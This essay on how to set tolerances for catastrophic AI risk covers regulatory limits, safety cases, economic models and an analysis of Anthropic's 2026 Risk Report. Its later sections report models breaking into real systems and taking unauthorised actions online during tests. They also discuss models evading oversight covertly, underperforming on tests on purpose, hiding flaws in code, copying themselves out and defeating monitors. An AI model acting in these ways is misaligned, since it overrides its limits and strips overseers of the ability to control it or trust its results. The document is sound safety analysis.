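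In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Someone who distrusts every number in the Delphi study can still support these reforms, because they don't depend on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

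### Society already lives with pandemics

Since 1918, five pandemics have each killed at least about a million people: the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That is a rate of about 4.6% a year, which is more than four million times the British line of 1 in 100 million and almost exactly the panel's yearly figure for dangerous capabilities under business as usual. If societies carry on under such a risk, it may seem odd to hold AI to the British line.

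But safety limits govern risks that someone chooses to create, and nobody chose to have pandemics. Societies also spend heavily to reduce the danger from disease, which they wouldn't do if they thought it acceptable. An AI risk of 2.5% a year would add to the existing risk from pandemics, raising the rate of such disasters by more than half.

The comparison does suggest a better way to set a number. The NRC chose its health objectives by taking 0.1% of a risk that people already face. A thousandth of the pandemic rate is about 1 in 22,000 a year, which would be a limit for all the world's AI together:

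- The panel's 2.5% is about 550 times over this limit.
- The 2026 forecasters' estimates for a million deaths are 30 times over it with slow progress, and 130 times with rapid progress.
- The 2022 superforecasters' minimum of 1 in 80,000 is below it, so their full estimate could fall on either side.

This limit is more than 4,000 times looser than the British one. Forecasters' estimates still exceed it, but by margins small enough that better evidence might bring them below it.

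### The number

The extended British line is a poor limit for general-purpose AI. It applies a judgment about 50 deaths to a toll 20,000 times as large, and it was meant for a single site. Nobody could ever show that a developer met it, because by the rule that aviation engineers use, confirming a rate of 1 in 100 million a year from a clean record would take 300 million years. A weaker claim is still reasonable, that the panel's estimates and those of most forecasters are far above any limit regulators would be likely to derive by their usual reasoning, although someone who trusts only the most optimistic superforecasters could reject this too.

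Existing numerical limits apply unchanged where AI is part of a regulated machine. A program that can crash an airliner has to satisfy the aviation rules, whether engineers wrote it or trained it. This is the hardest part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument to dispute. But it covers only a small share of what worried the Delphi panel, since a model that helps a criminal design a pathogen isn't part of anything a regulator certifies.

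### The method

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to trace each path to an accident step by step, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, and then turn the result into two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Once a developer has set how much risk it will tolerate, each level of danger implies a minimum level of control.

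Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of some disaster. A model that scores 40% on the test would create a 1 in 100 chance without safeguards, so the safeguards must remove 90% of the risk. The next model scores 60% and would create a 1 in 20 chance, so its safeguards must remove 98%. If the developer kept its old safeguards, the remaining risk would be five times what it tolerates. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few mitigations for the most serious risks, so in practice they may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

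Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of the method. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and its engineers begin one when they start designing a plant and update it until the plant closes. Most safety cases for frontier AI cover only the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers justify a claim of safety by pointing to choices made throughout development, not just to tests without a crash. The equivalent for AI might be a decision, before training begins, to leave dangerous biology out of the data. Feakins and colleagues also found a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two.

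Others doubt that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of arguing that a system is safe. They reply that a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk. They add that engineers call bad safety cases "paper safety", meaning documents used to approve decisions that have already been made.

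David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, favours borrowing a simpler approach from aviation and nuclear power, which Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* names as his models. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before each release. Both industries have also learned that safety layers can fail together, as the backup generators did at Fukushima.

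On balance, the method transfers well to advanced AI for finding weak points and comparing safeguards, but not for proving that the total risk is tiny. A staged model can show that closing an uncovered route matters more than improving a filter, even if every estimate in it is wrong by a factor of ten. Errors that large would make an estimate of total risk such as 1 in 100 million worthless.

### The institutions

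Licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant. *Taking control* (2023) argues that AI companies should likewise have to show that critical systems are safe before developing them, rather than auditors or regulators having to show that they are dangerous. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell says much the same about what developers should have to show regulators.

In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a letter that called for slowing progress at the frontier without stopping it, as a safety car slows a Formula 1 race. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing common standards among leading companies in democracies, and then seeking a wider deal with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the letter. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports Russell's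 reply that a new aircraft enters service only when it has passed its tests and been certified, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping that was enough time to finish testing.

A slower pace gives safety researchers more time but doesn't oblige anyone to wait for their results, so Russell's version is closer to what aviation does. But aircraft inspectors have decades of agreed tests, while nobody has agreed on tests that would show a frontier model to be safe. Until such tests exist, a strict burden of proof would effectively ban the most capable models. Whether that would be justified depends on how one weighs the benefits of AI.

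The case for an independent regulator is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any particular test. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the chief executives of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, since competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them. If a regulator bound every company in its country, none of them would have to disarm alone, but companies in other countries wouldn't be bound. A regulator that defers to the industry it oversees can also fail to prevent disasters, as happened with Fukushima and the 737 MAX. AI regulators would be especially prone to deference, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

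Incident reporting would be the easiest of the institutions to copy because it requires no probability estimate, no agreed test and no decision about what risk is acceptable. MIT Sloan mentions a tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative that links AI risks to more than 1,400 incidents. Such a tracker depends heavily on what becomes public, so it will leave out most near misses, which in aviation are often the most useful reports. The ice blockage at Heathrow killed nobody but led to a safer engine part across the whole fleet. Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters on its contractor platforms was a similar near miss, and other companies could check for the same gap only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

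Saeri and colleagues see a danger in relying on institutions, even though their panel gave developers and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk. Competition gives developers a reason to skip precautions and to lobby for weaker rules. The two main safeguards, a company and its regulator, could therefore end up "weakening together rather than compensating for one another", which would be a common-cause failure.

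## Choosing a tolerance that weighs benefits, costs and competitors

Whether it is reasonable to relax a risk tolerance after mitigations have halved the risk depends on how the tolerance was originally meant to work. People may want to relax it because AI is so useful or because a competitor would go ahead anyway.

### When a safeguard should change the tolerance

In the wood stove example, a swept chimney and a stone hearth left a 3 in 1,000 chance of a fire each year. Suppose a shop now sells a £30 spark guard that halves that chance to 1.5 in 1,000 (the figures are again invented).

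If the family has a *fixed limit* of 2 in 1,000, the guard brings the stove within that limit but gives the family no reason to change the limit.

*ALARP* requires cutting a risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth, so the guard changes what the family has to do. Before it went on sale, a risk of 3 in 1,000 might have been tolerable because nobody could reduce it cheaply. If the house is worth £200,000, removing 1.5 in 1,000 is worth £300 a year, ten times the price of the guard. Going without one is now intolerable, although the stove is exactly as dangerous as before. Similarly, once one AI company has shown that a cheap filter stops most dangerous biology requests, another company will find it harder to defend releasing a similar model without one.

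*Cost-benefit reasoning* can justify using the stove more. If the family lights it on 150 evenings a year, a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 is a risk of 1 in 50,000 per evening, or an expected loss of £4. The guard halves this to £2, so the stove is now worth lighting on mild evenings too. If the family lights it on 350 evenings, the yearly risk rises to 3.5 in 1,000, higher than before the guard. The family considers the 200 extra warm evenings worth that risk, but anyone who expected the guard to halve the number of house fires would be wrong.

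All three rules are defensible, but problems arise when a developer announces a fixed limit and then switches to cost-benefit reasoning once a valuable model exceeds it.

### Evidence from the road

People sometimes respond to protection by taking more risk, which psychologists and economists call *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the American car-safety rules of the 1960s had not reduced road deaths. People were more likely to survive a crash, he argued, but drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, which caused more crashes and killed more pedestrians. In a cleaner test in Munich in the 1980s, researchers compared taxis from one company with and without anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers drove more aggressively.

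Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, however, found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved the lives of people in cars, with no significant sign that drivers became more dangerous to others. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had gone further than Peltzman, proposing that people keep their risk at a preferred level, so protection has no lasting effect. But American road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1966 to about 10 in 2014, which is hard to explain if drivers offset every safety improvement by taking more risk. Wilde could answer that Americans had come to prefer less risk, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against his theory.

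Risk compensation is probably strongest where people notice the protection and gain something by taking more risk. Better brakes let a taxi driver reach the next fare sooner, while a padded dashboard doesn't. AI developers know which safeguards they have and earn more by releasing stronger models sooner, so they are closer to the taxi driver with better brakes. This is an analogy, and road studies can't show how large the effect would be for AI.

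A safeguard could even increase the danger by making a reckless launch attractive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Suppose a government would launch a system only if the chance of disaster were below 20%, and the chance is 30%, so it waits. If someone then publishes a safety technique that halves the chance to 15%, the government launches, and the risk from that system rises from zero to 15%.

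### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

Some economists derive the tolerance from the benefits of AI instead of from existing safety limits. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares a world with ordinary economic growth to one in which AI makes people much richer but might first kill everyone. If δ is the one-off chance of extinction and U is the total value of people's future lives, using AI is worthwhile when

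(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

The highest acceptable chance of extinction is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Jones assumes that income per person grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. He values a year of life at six times annual consumption, because Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year. He discounts the future by 2% a year, half of which reflects the yearly chance of dying.

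The result depends mostly on how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If c is income relative to today's, two common assumptions are:

- **Slow fall.** Each doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of a year of life, which is 6 + ln c. Adding up all future years gives 300 + 2,500g, where g is the growth rate.
- **Fast fall.** Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the value of a year is 7 − 1/c. Even infinite income would raise it only from 6 to 7. The total is 350 − 1/(0.02 + g).

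| | Slow fall | Fast fall |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future without AI (g = 2%) | 350 | 325 |
| Value of the future with AI (g = 10%) | 550 | 342 |
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction | 36% | 4.9% |

(Jones gives 35% for the slow case because he uses a value that falls very slightly faster.) When the value falls fast, ordinary growth already provides most of what money can offer, 325 out of a possible 350, so an AI system that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

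Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher incomes do, because the value of extra years doesn't shrink the way the value of extra money does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29% even if the value of extra money fell quickly as people got richer, and to 57% if it fell slowly.

Jones doesn't offer any of these as the right answer, but considers the formulas useful for seeing what the answer depends on. Russell's proposed limit for extinction risk is 1 in 100 million a year, and even 4.9% is about 49,000 times what that limit would allow over a century. Someone who accepts both Jones's approach and Russell's limit has to explain the difference, perhaps by rejecting the assumption that AI will multiply growth by five.

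A simpler version of Jones's model shows how a safety improvement can raise the total risk worth taking. AI carries a constant *yearly* chance of extinction, and society should keep using it as long as that chance, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is below the growth rate. At 2% a year, the product is 2% × 6 = 12%, which exceeds the 10% growth rate, so society should stop at once. At 1%, the product is only 6%. If the value of extra income falls slowly as people get richer, society should then continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer and life has become too valuable to risk. Halving the yearly risk therefore raises the acceptable total chance of extinction from zero to about 33%. If the value of extra income falls fast, the acceptable total rises to only 4%, reached after four and a half years.

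The formula doesn't apply directly to the Delphi figures, because most of the catastrophes that Saeri and colleagues asked about would leave nearly everyone alive. A 12% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $12 billion over five years, which the benefits of AI might easily exceed. If the catastrophe is instead a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the expected loss is $1.2 trillion. Someone weighing costs and benefits could therefore accept the panel's 12% for the financial loss but reject it for the deaths.

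### Delay as a third option

Jones's condition compares using AI with never using it, but most people who worry about AI would prefer to wait until it is safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long it would be worth waiting. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because without it everyone alive today will eventually die of other causes.

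His starting point is close to Jones's. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. Any risk below 97% would then be worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

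These cutoffs fall sharply once waiting is possible. Each year of delay costs the average person a 1 in 40 chance of dying first, so delay is worthwhile only while safety research improves the odds of surviving the launch by more than that. Bostrom calculates the best waiting time for many combinations of starting risk and research progress. The last column below follows from his waiting times:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch |
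|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

The faster safety research works, the less risk it is worth accepting. A developer who expects better safeguards next year has a weaker case for launching now than one who doesn't. This is compatible with Jones's result that a safer technology justified more total risk, because that result concerns safeguards that already exist, which make wider use more attractive.

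Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He also warns that a pause could backfire if work moves to less careful countries or to the military, or if computing power builds up and makes later progress more sudden.

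Conclusions about pauses are sensitive to modelling details. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's model. An August 2025 update to the post reported that an error had kept the code from finding the best overall answer, and that with the error corrected, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That is a little unfair, because the paper's tables often recommend waiting for years, and Bostrom denies that the analysis implies a policy by itself. But the tables recommend launching at a 19% risk of killing everyone if safety research is slow, and a developer in a hurry could easily quote that figure without the conditions.

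### People missing from the calculation

Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery, and people stand to lose very different amounts. Suppose it would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 10/30, or 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 1 − 60/80, or 25%. Launching when the risk is 33%, the average cutoff, would be a good bet for the older person but a bad one for the younger. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, and adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the ill and the poor have less to lose. Jones likewise expects poorer people to accept more risk, since extra income is worth more to them. Both arguments depend on poor people sharing in the gains, which in turn depends on who owns the technology.

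Bostrom's calculation also counts only people alive now, not future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that the author wouldn't argue that this is the correct stance. A high discount rate can have a similar effect. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that with positive discounting, faster growth now can outweigh later extinction, even if extinction is certain eventually. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the discount rate rather than to accept extinction.

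Giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In Jones's model, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation benefits from the longer lives. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than that, because it also ends everything people might have gone on to do, the cutoffs should be lower.

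### The risk left after spending enough

In later work, Jones takes the development of AI for granted and considers how much safety is worth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual output of $85,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

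On those assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation every year for a decade. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%, and any further cut would cost more than it was worth. The 0.67% is a residual risk in the strict sense, but it isn't a tolerance, because the model doesn't evaluate whether society should build AI at all.

The best amount to spend on mitigation varies widely with the assumptions. Across 10 million simulations, it averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or the money achieved little. The Delphi panel's scenario of "cost-effective" mitigations could therefore mean spending anything from nothing to a sixth of GDP, and few of the experts are likely to have imagined spending that much.

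Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest heavily, but doubts that governments would do it. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also destroy a country or a civilisation. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on planetary defence and cut the chance of losing its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives:

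$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Americans might care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or find small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also blames free-riding, since a country that deflects an asteroid pays the full cost of protecting everyone. She thinks this problem could be worse for AI, because other countries might respond to American restraint by taking *more* risk for economic gain, a form of risk compensation between countries.

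### Answering only for what a developer adds

Competition also motivates a different kind of tolerance, under which a developer answers only for its marginal risk, the danger its model adds to that from models already available. There is a good case for this in some decisions. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains a dangerous technique, refusing to explain it inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody. A careful company that held back might also lose customers and influence to a careless one.

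Several companies have written versions of this argument into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a similar clause, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The policy's February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind makes the related point in its 2025 framework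 that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

The main objection is that total risk can rise a lot without anyone being accountable for the increase. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 0.4% if both have safeguards. One company drops its safeguards, attackers switch to its model, and the risk rises to 1.2%. The other then drops its own, and the risk rises to 1.25%. The second company can truthfully say that it added only 0.05 percentage points. The first can now make a similar claim, because restoring its safeguards alone would remove only 0.05 points. Measured this way, the two companies together account for only 0.1 points of a 0.85-point increase.

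Comparing each model with the latest one on the market causes a slower version of the same problem. If every release adds 10% to the risk its predecessors created, the total doubles after about seven releases. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before AI could help attackers at all, would show the total increase.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent such a drift, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a change in tolerance. Campos and colleagues observed in 2025 that AI developers don't state how much risk they accept and reveal it only through their choice of safeguards.

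Khlaaf and Myers West object more broadly to using competition as a reason for weaker limits, particularly in military AI. Starr had worked on the atomic bomb and developed his approach to nuclear risk during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union, but he still thought society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now invoke a race with China to justify making that decision themselves, and that unreliable military systems could leave the United States weaker. A race may well be a good reason for a government to accept more risk, but the government should then say so and state how much.

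Marginal risk is therefore useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard on a particular model would achieve anything. It can't show whether the total risk is tolerable, and somebody other than the competing companies has to track the total.

### What the public has been asked

Campos and colleagues advise developers to consult the public when they set a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 0% for how it defines its tolerance, because the reviewers found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept.

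Existing polls wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because they tend to measure how likely people think harm is, not how much risk they find acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed American adults in 2025. According to its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely (a chance of at least 61%) to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developers built it "without proper safeguards".

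This wording elicits a forecast of something close to unmitigated risk. Someone who expects disaster without safeguards could accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, or could reject even a tiny remaining risk. "Significant harm" could also mean anything from widespread unemployment to extinction.

The survey also covered benefits. The Future of Life Institute reports that majorities considered the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI good reasons to develop it, and the risks good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were even more likely to see the risks as reasons against developing it. Most respondents evidently saw a trade-off, but their answers don't show at what probability they would change their minds.

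Research on self-driving cars comes closer to measuring a tolerance. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu and colleagues showed people in China different rates of fatal accidents and asked which they would accept. The answers implied that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be acceptable. However, people have a feel for the danger of ordinary driving but no such reference point for a disaster that kills a million.

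A similar question about advanced AI would have to state the outcome, the period, the benefits and the safeguards. For example, a pollster could ask whether people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years that AI kills a million people, if AI also cured most cancers. Half the sample should see the chance as odds and the other half as a percentage, because the format greatly affected answers in a 2022 public survey about extinction.

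## Judging the remaining risk of a released model

Nobody has established how much AI risk the public would accept, but companies still have to decide whether the risk from their latest models is tolerable. Anthropic explains its decisions in periodic risk reports. Its 14 August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on 15 July. The strongest were Claude Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

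Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to come from its internal use of them than from customers' use. Its staff give the models access to code, training data and research systems. The company therefore reviews a model before using it widely internally. This review is much shorter than a full assessment, and most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

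### Three dangers, rated in words

The Risk Report covers three ways in which AI could lead to a catastrophe:

- Misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model with access to an organisation's systems deliberately tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- Automated research. AI speeds up science so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, gives a model with dangerous goals powerful new technology, or makes AI itself improve at an extreme pace.
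- Chemical and biological weapons. A model helps people make them. Anthropic assesses known weapons and novel ones separately.

Cyberattacks are not on the list, although the Delphi panel ranked "weapons and cyberattacks" among the likeliest causes of a catastrophe. Zvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but finds it odd to leave them out. The misalignment category also excludes honest mistakes, such as sloppy code. Zvi objects that most of the damage was incidental in a recent series of failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

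Anthropic states its verdicts as "low" or "very low", and neither term has a strict definition. The company could have used numbers, as it did when it estimated the risk from novel biological weapons. Three ratings are now worse than the ones it published in February:

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, since revised to low | Low |

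Accounts differ on the rating for automated research in the second row. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the rating stayed at "low" but with less conviction, because the models now do too well on Anthropic's best tests for the results to mean much. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the February report and gives its verdict as "very low". METR's account is safer to follow because its reviewers were assessing that exact claim.

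Anthropic revised the weapons rating after it discovered that its contractor platforms had lacked biological filters for eleven months. The original rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, and nobody outside the company could have known.

### Why the misalignment rating changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating stayed at "very low" in February, then rose to "low" in August because of several security incidents.

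On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking skills. An outside company had set up the test environment wrongly, which left it connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had allowed internet access. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

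Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model argues itself into whatever conclusion suits its task, and the second was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow assignment. This explanation came two weeks after the Risk Report, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of the British incident when it settled on a rating of "low".

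Anthropic thought that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and presented the change as a precaution against greater uncertainty. Zvi disagrees and leans towards "medium". He also points out that the overall rating could never have been "very low", because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. One part is the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model, which Anthropic itself rates as "low".

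### Eight claims, and one that holds up the others

Anthropic builds the misalignment verdict from eight claims, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
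4. Severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3.
7. The eight routes to harm that Anthropic examined cover enough of the danger.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

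Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. By this definition, a model can be misaligned even if all its outputs look harmless.

For each kind of misalignment, the risk is a product of three factors:

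risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic describes these factors in words. The figures below are invented but roughly follow its wording. They measure harm as the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Chance of catastrophe if unchecked | Share that safeguards miss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
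| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Unknown, broad | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Unknown, only in some contexts | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Total | | | | 0.09% |

The low total depends on claim 1. Anthropic has seen no sign of broad hidden misalignment, which is reassuring only if its models could not have hidden it. If they could have, the chance that it exists might be 10% instead of 1%, the chance of misalignment in some contexts might be 30%, and safeguards might miss 90% of the harm from either kind. The total would then be about 1.2%, thirteen times as high.

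The word "unlikely" leaves some doubt about claim 1. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the claim is false, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.09% + 0.1 × 1.2%, or about 0.2%, more than double the figure in the table. A hidden ability to evade oversight would be a common-cause failure, because it would defeat both the tests and the monitoring at once. According to Zvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 did.

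The words are also vague. On the official scale used by US intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance. Anthropic surely means a far lower chance in claim 3, but readers have to guess how much lower.

The evidence for claim 1 comes mainly from tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, keeping incriminating details out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moments to misbehave. These are sensible things to test. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test and do badly on purpose.

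Claim 5 has a similar dependence. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that its monitoring would detect at least one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. This argument is strong if a model misbehaves at random, but much weaker if the model waits for moments when nobody is watching, and it doesn't help with an irreversible act that needs to succeed only once. Anthropic argues separately that it would catch and contain irreversible acts, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Zvi adds that the company failed to notice the three break-ins during testing until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

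Zvi rejects claim 7 outright. The eight routes include deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models and interfering with a government's decisions. He considers the list useful, but objects that Anthropic designed its defences with those routes in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle a ninth. A fairer test would use dangers that the designers had never seen.

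Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the result. One concern in that review, which Zvi shares, is that training may teach a model to do well on alignment tests without making it better aligned.

### METR accepted the verdict but not the argument

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

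On this view, the residual risk is low because the unmitigated risk is low. That doesn't show whether a stronger model would be safe, so METR's agreement about the models of 15 July can't be carried over to stronger ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date. If the safeguards had been the main reason the risk was low, there would be at least some reason to expect them to help with the next model.

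METR had taken a similar position on the February report. In that report, Anthropic supported its verdict on automated research partly with a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

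That reasoning is sound for a May review of a model that had been out for months, but a company can't use it on the day of release, because nobody outside the company has had time to discover what the model can do.

Judging this risk is hard partly because outsiders have no agreed method for doing it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" what companies say about losing control of AI, because they don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She also doubts that anyone can confidently set an upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

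### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI was helping. The threshold is meant as an early warning. The catastrophe it is meant to warn of is much more extreme, with AI progress speeding up further progress until a single year brings an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times. A company could therefore cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

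Anthropic also tests how far its models could replace its researchers. In one test, CoBench, a model has to diagnose the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could handle reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff.

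In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the Risk Report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private version's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

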